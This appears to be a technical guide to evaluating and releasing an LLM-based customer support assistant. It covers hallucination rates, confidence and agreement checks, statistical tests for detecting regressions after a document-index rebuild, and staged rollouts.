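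Real models have shown the same pattern. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of a set of difficult factual questions correctly. But Grok 4 gave wrong answers to 64% of the remaining questions and GPT-5 to 81%, or about 39% and 49% of all questions asked.

### How often current models guess

Those results come from a test that Artificial Analysis still runs in an updated form. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

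wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore excludes the questions a model gets right and measures how often it answers wrongly when it could have abstained. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

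A low rate doesn't make a model the best choice, because a model can get one by declining to answer nearly every question. Artificial Analysis reports that the lowest rate on an older set of questions, 1%, belonged to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. It helps to convert the rates into answers per 100 questions. The wrong answers in this table and the figure of 65 for Opus 5.5 are calculated from the published rates and scores.

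| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score (wrong = −1) | Score if wrong = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17.3 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 46 | 42 |

Opus 5.5 comes first on accuracy and last if a wrong answer costs three points.

The two Gemini models show how an upgrade can raise both accuracy and confident errors. For every 100 questions, Carbon gave about ten more right answers than Argon and two or three more wrong ones. A newer model may know more and also answer more of the questions it is unsure about. If Carbon otherwise answered as Argon did, its extra answers were right about 80% of the time. That is worthwhile when the threshold is 75%, as the last column shows. With a penalty of 9, Argon would score 29 points and Carbon 17. Upgrades don't always increase confident errors. Using the older questions, Artificial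 Analysis found that the rate fell from 92% to 51% and accuracy rose by four points when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra.

Each figure was also measured at a particular reasoning-effort setting. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at "max" effort and the Gemini models at "high", which was the top setting for Argon, according to Artificial Analysis. More effort doesn't reliably help. On the older questions, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next setting up. On a test of reasoning over long documents, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at the setting above it, Artificial Analysis reports. That test has only 100 tasks, so part of the gap may be due to chance. Still, a team that changes the effort setting should count abstentions and wrong answers again, as it would for a new model.

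None of these rates predicts how often the shop's assistant will invent a policy, because the assistant answers from documents. In the test, models answer 3,000 private questions once each, without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The shop can measure its own rate with the unanswerable questions in its test set.

The test may also weaken the incentive to guess. Artificial Analysis' overall index, which developers compete to lead, weights accuracy on these questions at 10% and avoiding hallucinations at 5%. For a model with Carbon's results, an extra answer raises the index only if it has nearly a 60% chance of being right. Humanity's Last Exam is one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know". Artificial Analysis says another of its indexes uses multiple-choice questions from that exam but adds an option to decline.

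### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Two rates matter for a check that runs while the customer waits: the detection rate, which is the share of wrong answers it blocks, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of right answers it blocks. Both depend on the application, so the shop has to measure them on its own labelled answers.

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates them to generate a reply, but not every supplier provides them. A low probability on the token "14" suggests that the model could easily have produced another number. The probability of a whole reply is harder to interpret. If a reply has 20 tokens and each has a probability of 98%, the whole reply has a probability of only 67%, even if nothing in it is doubtful. Probability is also split between different wordings of the same answer. A model might give "14 days"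 55% and "two weeks" 45%, and a check that scored each wording separately would block a correct answer.

Confidence scores may also be poorly calibrated. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that post-training to reduce hallucinations also makes calibration worse.

The shop can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which takes only a few more tokens, or tell it to answer only when it is sure. The second instruction doesn't always work. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

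The model's confidence percentages need to be checked against how often its answers are right. If the shop collects 200 answers marked "95% sure" and finds that 170 are right, it should treat that label as 85%. It also has to repeat the check whenever the model changes. If a new model marks nearly every answer "95% sure", a rule that blocks answers below 90% will block almost nothing and raise no error.

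### Agreement among repeated answers

DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays suggest another check, which is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The check has to compare meanings, since the wording nearly always differs. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues described a way to do this in *Nature* in 2024, using a measure called semantic entropy. The software samples several answers at a temperature above 0, and a language model groups those that imply each other. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, then

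semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

When ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. When seven say "14 days" in different words and three say "30 days", it is 0.61. When all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. The application abstains if the entropy is above a chosen limit.

The grouping can cause false alarms. In the Thinking Machines experiment, some replies gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as Queens and others as New York City. Being born in Queens implies being born in New York City, but not the reverse, so a strict grouping would count two correct answers as a disagreement.

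Requiring more samples to agree blocks more wrong answers, but also more right ones. Suppose the shop samples five answers to each question. On one question, each sample has a 90% chance of giving the right answer. On another, each has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, and the remaining 40% is spread across different answers. If all five samples must agree, the check lets the wrong answer through 8% of the time but blocks the right one 41% of the time. If four out of five are enough, it blocks the right answer 8% of the time but lets the wrong one through 34% of the time.

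The check also means paying for five answers to each question, plus the comparisons between them. If the shop ran it only on its 667 daily questions about the refund window, it would generate 2,668 more answers a day, an increase of 13%.

The shop can't detect an error that appears in every sample, however many samples it takes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one. If it had answered 2 all ten times, the entropy would have been 0.

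Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that a model gets right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the leading model scored 92.4%, so even the best model gets some easy questions wrong at least occasionally. The score doesn't distinguish a question that a model misses once in a hundred attempts from one it misses every time, and repeated sampling helps only with the first.

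### Checking claims against documents

The shop can also run the claim check it uses in grading before each reply goes out. A second model compares the reply with the documents the assistant retrieved, and if a claim has no support, the application removes it, tries again or passes the question to a person. This adds at least one model call and some delay to every reply. With a top reasoning model, checking every reply would cost about $1,580 a day, roughly the same as grading every reply, though a smaller model might do the job for much less.

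The check works best against invented claims. If the assistant offers gift wrapping for $3 and the help pages don't mention gift wrapping, the claim has no source. The check would also catch a guess about the refund window if the index returned no page about refunds.

The check raises false alarms when a true statement comes from outside the retrieved pages. For example, "Sorry, your 14 days ended last Tuesday" depends on the delivery date, which is in the order system, not on the policy page. The checking model therefore needs to see the replies from the assistant's tools as well as the retrieved pages. It may also need to do date arithmetic, which it can get wrong.

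A claim check can't block an omission, because it examines only what the reply contains. In the shop, a reply that correctly gave the 14-day window but left out that sale items are excluded would pass. Omissions can become more common after an upgrade. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on one coding test because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

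### Setting the threshold

Every one of these checks needs a cutoff, and the right cutoff depends on what errors and abstentions cost. Suppose a wrong answer costs L and passing the question to a person, who gets it right, costs c. The assistant should answer only if the expected cost of an error is lower than the cost of a person's time:

(1 − p) × L < c, or p > 1 − c / L

A person who earns $25 an hour and takes one minute per question costs about $0.42 per question. If a wrong refund-window answer costs $20, as the shop guesses, the assistant should answer those questions only when it is at least 98% likely to be right. For other questions, where an error costs $1, 58% is enough. If a person needs five minutes, the refund threshold falls to about 90%, and the other questions should never go to a person, because each would cost $2.08 to avoid a $1 error. A single threshold for the whole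 application would be wrong for at least one of the two groups.

This formula requires a calibrated probability, which the shop may not have. The shop can also choose a cutoff by running the check on labelled answers and counting the answers it blocks at each setting. The rates below are invented and, for simplicity, are the same for all questions. Costs cover errors and staff time, at one minute per question.

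| Setting | Wrong answers blocked | Right answers blocked | Wrong answers sent | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | $3,267 |
| Loose (detects 50%, false alarms 5%) | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | $2,425 |
| Strict (detects 80%, false alarms 25%) | 1,600 | 4,500 | 400 | $3,195 |

Right answers outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so even a check with a 5% false-alarm rate blocks almost as many right answers as wrong ones. The strict setting lets through the fewest errors, but it sends staff 6,100 questions a day, which is more than 100 hours of work, and the shop saves almost nothing compared with having no check. If the strict setting ran only on refund-window questions, staff would answer about 200 of them a day and the shop would avoid most of its $20 errors.

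The shop should choose the cutoff on one set of labelled answers and confirm it on another, as it does with prompts. It should also measure the rates separately for the types of question where wrong answers are most expensive, because the detection rate could be 50% overall and zero on those questions.

### Errors that pass every check

After the rebuild, the assistant retrieves the old policy page, which plainly states 30 days, so the token "30" has a high probability and the assistant is likely to state high confidence if asked. Repeated samples all draw on the same page and give the same answer. The claim check finds the 30-day rule on that page and passes the reply.

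Agreement on refund questions may even rise after the rebuild, because every sample now gives the same false date. Before the rebuild, one refund answer in ten was wrong, and at least some of those errors would probably have varied from sample to sample.

With the loose setting, the application would block none of the 667 wrong answers about the refund window, but still half of the 1,933 wrong answers to other questions. Customers would receive about 1,630 wrong answers a day, up from 1,000. Blocked replies would fall slightly, from 1,900 to about 1,840, because none of the refund answers would look doubtful any more. The regression would look like a small improvement on a chart of blocked replies, even though the daily cost would rise from $2,425 to about $15,100.

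The shop can catch this error only by comparing the reply with something other than the retrieved page, such as the short file of main rules it keeps for its judge model. A simple rule could block any reply that gives a return window other than 14 days, in any wording the shop can anticipate, and send the question to staff. After the rebuild, staff would have to answer up to 667 extra questions a day, at a cost of about $280, but the shop would avoid about $13,300 in disputes and goodwill. Such rules cover only facts the shop has thought to list, and it has to update them on the day the policy changes, or they will start blocking correct answers.

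## Telling a real drop from noise

A test score moves a little even when nobody has changed anything, so a team needs to know how large a drop chance alone can produce. Suppose the shop runs its 500 test cases before and after the index rebuild, and a person who knows the policy grades the answers. The assistant gets 450 right (90%) before the rebuild and 435 (87%) after. A different set of 500 questions would have given slightly different scores.

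The standard error is the typical gap between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. For n independent questions and an accuracy of a, it is

standard error = √(a × (1 − a) / n)

That comes to 1.3 percentage points for the first score and 1.5 for the second. If the shop treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

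√(1.3² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.0 points

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured value, so here it runs from a 7-point drop to a 1-point gain. Two equally good versions would differ by 3 points or more about 14% of the time. This probability is called the p-value, and researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 5%. On this calculation, the shop can't tell whether the rebuild lowered the score or the drop was due to chance.

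### Comparing the same questions

That calculation ignores the fact that both versions answered the same 500 questions. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so much of the luck in choosing questions cancels out. To use this, the shop counts how each case changed:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 425 | 25 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 40 |

McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the 35 cases that changed. If neither version is better, each of those cases is as likely to have changed in one direction as in the other, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the chance that 35 tosses split at least as unevenly as 25 to 10:

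p = 2 × Σ C(35, k) / 2³⁵ ≈ 0.017

where k runs from 25 to 35 and C(35, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 35. The doubling covers uneven splits in either direction. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, leave it out because they only want to detect models that have got worse, which would give the shop a p-value of 0.008. That is reasonable if the team decides on it before looking at the results.

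The standard error also shrinks. With b cases broken and c repaired out of n, it is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

or 1.2 points for the shop, down from 2.0. The interval for the drop now runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points. For compressed language models, Kübler and colleagues estimate that treating the scores as independent typically overstates the uncertainty about 2.2 times. With about 25,000 questions, their paired test attributed a drop of only 0.79 points to a real decline.

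The list of changed cases is also the quickest way to find the cause. Of the shop's 25 newly wrong answers, 15 concern the refund window, and all 15 give it as 30 days. The other ten and the ten newly right answers are spread across postage, sizes and gift cards. Reading all 25 takes less than half an hour. The 3-point fall in the average would have looked the same if every kind of answer had become slightly worse. Saberidokht makes a similar point about Airbnb's tests, in which engineers check where two systems differ as well as which has the higher average.

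### Good updates that break old answers

Research on negative flips began with image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) define the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting values. Both were right on 78.3% of the images, but they differed on 10.4%. If the differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would turn 5.2% of the answers from right to wrong without changing overall accuracy.

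Language models behave in much the same way. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained successive versions of open models on the same tasks and compared their answers. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked four small models 2,000 exam questions, ten times each, and counted a question as worse only if accuracy on it fell by more than ordinary variation would explain.

| Update and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Cases that got worse |
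|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, everyday situations | 72.7% | 72.9% | 10.3% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2, school mathematics | 24.5% | 33.1% | 8.5% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, everyday situations | 69.8% | 78.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, exam questions | 37.0% | 38.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, exam questions | 44.9% | 47.7% | 12.7% |

The losses in the second row, 8.5% of all the questions, are about 35% of those Llama 1 had answered correctly, even though the row looks like a clear success. Losses can also be concentrated in one subject. In Cacioli's tests, Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, while Qwen 3 got worse in law.

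Predicting which answers an update will break would save a lot of testing. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression*, tried this on five updates that raised average accuracy by 4–20 points. On one set of coding problems, each update still broke 10–17 of the 43–125 answers that the old model had got right. The difficulty of a problem for the old model did not fully explain which answers broke. The old model's low confidence gave some warning on multiple-choice questions, less on mathematics and even less on code. Comparing the two models' token probabilities sometimes helped with code and harder mathematics, but no signal worked best everywhere.

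Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the clearest success, this raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In other cases, the old model's answers introduced about as many errors as they corrected. Running the whole test set on both versions is simpler for the shop.

Developers can reduce negative flips during training. Echterhoff and colleagues cut them by up to 40% by training the new model to imitate the old one on words the new model got wrong. But this requires access to the model's weights, which developers who rent their model don't have.

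These language models are all small by current standards. Higher accuracy lowers the maximum share of negative flips, because the share of newly broken cases can't exceed the new model's error rate. But even at 90% accuracy, up to 10% of the shop's cases could be newly broken.

### Flips that are only noise

Many flips can occur even when the assistant hasn't changed. Suppose that for 60 of the 500 questions, it answers correctly four times out of five. Each of those questions has a 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, chance of being answered correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Two runs of the same version will therefore produce about ten negative flips and about ten in the other direction. This is enough to explain all the shop's flips outside the refund window.

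*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) treats flips as a warning sign in their own right, reporting that compressing models usually changed accuracy by no more than two points but flipped up to 13.6% of answers. Kübler and colleagues reply that harmless changes cause flips too. When they reran the same model, or moved it to different software or chips, 1.3–2.8% of results flipped with no significant loss of accuracy. They also compressed one Llama model in two ways. One flipped 8.7% of results and left accuracy unchanged, while the other flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points. Because the flip rates were so similar, distinguishing the two required comparing how many results flipped from right to wrong with how many flipped from wrong to right.

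One way to separate noise from damage is to run the old version twice and compare the answers. If the shop does this before the rebuild and about ten answers change in each direction, right to wrong and wrong to right, it should expect roughly as many in any comparison. After the rebuild, ten answers are newly right but 25 are newly wrong, about 15 more than expected from noise.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured this noise in models that choose one option from a fixed list. Restarting the same model with identical settings changed between 0 and 22 of 2,400 choices, depending on the software and the number format. Compressing the models to 4 bits per number changed 84–139 choices, well above that range. When one of the compressed models was run on 31,275 questions, 436 of its choices got worse, but improvements elsewhere meant that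 its score changed by a net six.

A matching number of improvements therefore doesn't prove that the negative flips are noise. To find out which ones are real, the shop can ask each changed question again, say five times with each version. A refund question will be right all five times before the rebuild and wrong all five times after it. A question that flipped only by chance will get similar results from both versions. The first run should not count, because the shop picked the questions for their unusual results in that run. Repeating the 35 changed cases takes 350 answers, while repeating the whole set would take 5,000.

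This shortcut can miss damage that didn't show up in the first run. Cacioli compared single runs at temperature 0 with the ten-run results for the Llama update. Of 329 questions that flipped in the single runs, 83 (25%) showed no reliable change over ten. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. A question whose success rate falls from 100% to 60%, for instance, will still pass a single run more often than not. Part of the mismatch may come from temperature, since the ten runs used 0.7. Even ten runs leave some doubt about the totals, because the number of worse answers from Qwen was no higher than the number Cacioli got by shuffling the version labels.

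Repeating every question, if the shop can afford it, also makes the overall comparison more precise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest drop a team can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7.5. The team should average the answers to each question before making the comparison, because ten answers to one question don't count as ten independent questions.

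Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 just to get steadier scores, because that changes what the test measures. For example, a model's chance of being right might be spread evenly between one third and 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At the normal temperature, it scores about 67%. At temperature 0, it always gives its more likely answer, so it scores 75% by correctly answering every question on which its chance of being right was above 50%. The shop should test at the same temperature it uses for customers.

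### Questions that pass or fail together

The formulas so far assume independent questions, but test sets often contain groups of related ones. Someone may write ten questions about one help page, or reword one question ten times. If the assistant gets all ten right or all ten wrong, the ten results provide little more information than one.

Miller corrects for this by treating related questions as a cluster. For independent questions, the squared standard error is calculated from the sum of each question's squared deviation from the average. The correction also adds the products of the deviations of different questions in the same cluster, which raises the standard error when those questions tend to pass or fail together. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. On a test that repeats each mathematics problem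 in several languages, it was nearly twice as large.

The shop's 17 or so refund questions form a cluster because they all depend on one page. Accounting for this raises the standard error of the overall 3-point drop from 1.2 points to about 3.0, so the drop can no longer be distinguished from chance. McNemar's test has the same weakness, since it treats 15 failures with one cause as independent.

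The refund fault is still real, since it appears every time anyone asks about refunds. But the test is a limited measure of accuracy in general, because a different number of questions would have failed if the rebuild had dropped the gift card page instead. The shop should therefore report the refund failures as one fault and score the remaining questions separately. Among those, ten flipped each way, which gives no sign of a decline.

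### False alarms from many slices

Scoring slices separately also produces more false alarms. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that 20 independent tests at the 5% level will give one false alarm on average when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one is 64%. A team that checks 20 slices after every release will therefore keep getting false alarms and may soon stop investigating them.

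The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 slices, each needs a p-value below 0.0025. The refund slice easily meets this threshold, because 15 broken cases and no repaired ones give a p-value of 0.00006. Smaller slices may be unable to meet it. If every flip in a slice is negative, six flips are enough at the ordinary 5% level, but the corrected level requires ten, so a slice with nine cases could fail completely without raising an alarm.

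The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags, rather than the chance of having any. Kübler and colleagues use a third method for the task with the most striking drop. They simulate coin tosses for every task many times and count how often the worst simulated result looks as bad as the real one. For one compressed model, a test on all the questions together gave a p-value of 0.21, while this method gave 0.014. One task may have really declined without a clear drop in the total, but the study tested 13 compressed models, so getting one p-value this low by chance wouldn't be very surprising.

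A false alarm on a slice takes the shop little more than a few minutes of reading and a rerun to check, so it can use the ordinary 5% level to decide which slices to investigate, then confirm any problem on fresh questions. It should also choose the slices before it sees the results, because an engineer who browses the failures until a pattern appears has in effect run far more than 20 tests.

### How many cases a test needs

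Before running a test, the shop can work out whether it has enough cases to find the drop it cares about. Miller gives a formula, which for one answer per question and a significance level of 5% becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / drop²

The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting the drop, at 80%. For a paired comparison of right-or-wrong answers, the variance is roughly the share of cases that flip. The table assumes that accuracy starts at 90%, that 4% of cases flip by chance, and that the questions are independent.

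| Real drop | Cases needed, same questions for both versions | Cases needed per version, different questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 14,700 |
| 2 points | 1,200 | 3,800 |
| 3 points | 600 | 1,800 |
| 5 points | 280 | 680 |

With 500 cases, the shop has about a 72% chance of detecting a 3-point drop, which is how much one line of Claude Code's prompt lowered the score on one evaluation. It would usually miss a 1-point drop, which means 200 more wrong answers a day. If a judge model understates differences, the shop needs even more cases. The last column better reflects a live rollout, where different customers ask different questions.

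These formulas are approximations that work best with many cases. A popular alternative, the bootstrap, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results. Arawjo simulated smaller tests and warns against using the bootstrap on sets of fewer than 100 cases. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 cases, so the shop's refund slice is barely large enough.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing questions that give the same result in every run. They ran a model ten times on about 12,000 exam questions, and a little over half remained after the removal. The smaller set still contained 86–89% of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. Removing questions this way would be a mistake for the shop, though it may work for compression, which mostly changes borderline answers. Before the rebuild, the assistant may have given the 14-day limit correctly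 in every run, in which case the shop would have removed the questions that were about to fail.

A perfect score needs an error margin too. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if the assistant invents no policies in 300 test questions, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 200 invented policies a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the shop would need 3,000 questions without a failure. After only 17 refund answers, all of them correct, the failure rate could still be about 16%.

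Blagojevich and Sunderland found no changes in 2,400 choices for their restarts and give a limit of 0.15%, slightly higher than the 0.125% from the rule of three. The difference arises because they use a two-sided interval, which replaces the 3 with about 3.7.

### Showing that a new version is no worse

Many teams release a new version if the test finds "no significant drop", a rule that is easier to pass when the test is poor. Suppose the shop had used only 100 cases and seen the same 3-point fall, with five answers broken and two repaired. The p-value would be 0.45, and the faulty index would pass.

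A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. The team first decides how large a drop it could accept, called the margin. It then releases the new version only if the data rule out anything worse:

measured drop + 1.64 × standard error < margin

With 100 cases, the upper limit on the shop's true drop is 3 + 1.64 × 2.6, or about 7.3 points, so the version fails with any smaller margin. A harmless prompt edit that breaks 12 of 500 answers and repairs 12 others has a measured drop of zero and an upper limit of 1.6 points, so it passes with a margin of 2 points but fails with a margin of 1.

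Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, show how much the two rules can differ. Suppose a new version is truly 20 points worse on some slice, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points, which is plausible for a slice of about 20 questions. The "no significant drop" rule would allow the release 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time.

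They also simulated a version with 32 slices of 512 cases each, where one slice had fallen slightly further than the margin allowed. The first rule released it in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. A version so close to the margin would do little extra harm, so the 99.7% overstates the practical danger. But the first rule got worse as the number of slices grew, because correcting for many tests made each alarm harder to trigger. The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction when every slice has to pass, because a bad version gets through only if its worst slice passes by luck.

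The test needs a correction when a team tries many versions on the same cases. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 unacceptable versions without a correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% threshold by 100 reduced that to 3.0%. The shop can avoid the problem by using its ordinary cases to choose one candidate, then testing only that one on the held-back cases.

This rule also blocks good versions. Zhang and colleagues tried it on small models that read handwritten digits, with a margin of 3 points for each digit. New versions that averaged about 95.5% accuracy, against 94.8% for the old one, failed every time, partly because the test had only 35–37 images of each digit. If the shop's new version is exactly as good as the old one and 4% of cases flip by chance, the shop needs about 620 cases to give it an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, and about 2,500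 with a 1-point margin. When a version fails, the shop keeps the old one while it collects more cases. Waiting is sensible for an optional prompt edit but harder when the supplier is about to withdraw the old model.

The margin is a business decision, and people will be tempted to choose it after seeing the result. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) set a margin of 5 points in advance for comparing systems on 635 rules. One system matched GPT-5.2 within that margin, but the study could show a match with Opus 4.6 only within 7 points, so it didn't claim one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the tightest margin its data support. For the shop's prompt edit, that method would give 1.6 points. The introspection study had more than 11,000 trials, so, unlike in a small test, even a trivial difference would have been statistically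 significant.

A single margin for the whole test set could miss a large drop in refund accuracy. If the assistant got only half of the refund answers wrong, rather than all, overall accuracy would fall by less than 1.5 points, within a 2-point margin. So the refund slice needs its own margin and more than 17 questions. With 100 questions and two flips each way, the shop could rule out a drop of more than about 3.3 points in that slice.

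Small permitted losses can also add up. Five releases that each lose 1.5 points would lower the shop's score from 90% to 82.5%, even though each loss was within the margin. To catch this, the shop can keep the answers from one good early version and compare each new release's answers with those as well as with the previous release's.

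## Deciding on a release and rolling it out in stages

The shop's engineers can use a margin to judge whether a new version has passed, but they also need a release procedure that requires them to run the test and hold back a version that fails. The shop should write the procedure before there is a result to argue about. The rebuilt index that broke the refund answers went live overnight without anyone deciding to release it, because the shop treated only code changes as releases.

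### Which changes to test and which results to block

The procedure has to cover prompts, settings, tool descriptions and the document index as well as code and the model, but it can treat them differently. Grading the full test set costs $40, which is trivial for a change of model but adds up to $14,600 a year for rebuilding the index every night. If the shop tested each rebuild at the 5% level, it would also get about 18 false alarms a year when nothing was wrong.

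| Change | What the shop runs | What blocks the change |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Full test set on both versions, an unseen parallel run, a staged rollout | A possible drop larger than the margin, overall or on refunds; a repeated failure on a past incident |
| Prompt, setting, tool description or code that builds the model's input | Full test set on both versions | The same |
| Edited help page | The cases that name that page, with updated reference answers | A wrong answer to any of them |
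| Nightly index rebuild | Known questions, each with the page it should retrieve | Any missing page |

The check in the last row would have stopped the shop's fault. The import script builds the new index beside the live one, a second script searches the new index using the known questions, and the application switches over only if every search finds the right page. The search for the refund question would have returned the old policy page, so the check would have failed and customers would have kept the previous night's index. This check needs no judge model and gives the same result every time, so the shop can safely let it block a rebuild at three in the morning.

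Less reliable signals should only trigger a warning, and the release can go ahead once someone has looked at the result and written down an explanation. The shop might treat a rise in answer length this way, or a drop in one slice that is significant at the usual 5% level. If each of 20 slices could block a release at that level, the shop would stop most of its harmless releases, and its engineers would soon find a way around the procedure.

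### Overruling a block and going back

Sometimes the shop should release a version that has failed, perhaps because the supplier is about to withdraw the old model. The shop should name one person in advance to make that decision, and it shouldn't be the person who made the change. Whoever decides should record the reason and a date to review it. For refunds, the obvious choice is the support manager, whose team will handle the disputes. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks such as cyberattacks, separates the roles in a similar way. An advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

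The shop can roll back quickly only if it has kept the whole old version. It can save the prompt, settings, model name, tool descriptions, code and index together under one release number, and log that number with every reply. The log then also shows which customers received answers from the faulty version. Even after the shop fixes the assistant, those customers will still believe they have 30 days, so the shop has to write to them or honour the false date.

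Restoring an old index can also cause errors. If the shop restores a copy from before the policy change, it brings back the 30-day page and creates the fault it was trying to undo. The shop should therefore run the known-question check on a restored version too.

### Running the new version unseen

In a shadow run, the application sends a copy of each incoming question to the new version and stores its answer, but shows the customer only the old version's reply. This tests the new version on questions outside the test set without exposing customers to its mistakes.

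Both versions answer the same questions, so the shop can use a paired comparison, which needs about 600 questions to detect a 3-point drop. At 1,000 copied questions a day, collecting them takes less than a day. A judge model can pick out the pairs that differ in substance for a person to read. If 7% differ, as in the shop's test set, the person would read 42 pairs. About 20 of the 600 questions would concern the refund window, and roughly 18 of those answers would have changed from 14 days to 30.

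Conversations are harder to test this way because a customer's second message responds to the old version's first answer, and the new version has to continue a conversation it didn't start. If the assistant can issue refunds, both versions might issue the same one, so the shop has to give the new version a stand-in for any tool that changes something. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related exercise, which simulated a deployment on traffic from the company's own use of its coding tool, Codex, to forecast misbehaviour.

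### Widening the release in stages

A shadow run can't show how customers react. In a staged rollout, the shop gives the new version to a small share of customers and increases that share if the measurements stay acceptable. With 5% of customers on the faulty index, the assistant would give 30 new wrong answers a day instead of 600, costing about $600 instead of $12,000.

If the shop picks those customers at random, the rollout is also an A/B test, an experiment that compares two versions on randomly assigned groups. Without random assignment, the groups' results may differ for reasons other than the version. Staff and enthusiastic volunteers ask different questions from ordinary customers, and this week's customers may ask harder questions than last week's. The shop should keep each customer on one version instead of assigning each question separately, or the same person might be told "14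 days" at noon and "30 days" an hour later.

The two groups answer different questions, so the test needs many more answers than a paired one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87% at the 5% level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770 graded answers

A 5% rollout produces 1,000 answers a day from the new version. The old version produces 19,000, so the new one sets the pace.

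| Real drop | Graded answers per group | Days if the shop grades every new answer | Days if it grades a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14,700 | 15 | 147 |
| 2 points | 3,800 | 4 | 38 |
| 3 points | 1,770 | 2 | 18 |
| 5 points | 680 | 1 | 7 |

These figures assume perfect grading and independent answers. The shop's judge model makes a 3-point drop look like about 2 points, so each group needs about 4,500 answers, or five days' worth. Repeat questions from the same customers lengthen the test further.

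The shop would detect the refund fault much sooner if it scored refund answers separately. About 33 of the 1,000 daily answers concern the refund window. If the shop graded only a tenth of them, it would see about three on the first day, all wrong. If the assistant were still right 90% of the time, the chance of three wrong answers in a row would be one in a thousand. The long waits in the table apply to faults that affect a small share of answers to every kind of question.

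A smaller rollout doesn't by itself reduce the harm done before the shop has enough evidence. If the shop grades every answer, it needs 1,770 of them from the new version whether 5% or 50% of customers supply them, and about 53 of those will be newly wrong either way. If it grades only a tenth, the new version has to answer 17,700 questions first, and about 530 of those answers will be newly wrong. A smaller rollout does limit the harm done while the results wait for someone to read them. If nobody reads them until the next morning, the extra day adds 30 wrong answers at 5% and 600 at full release.

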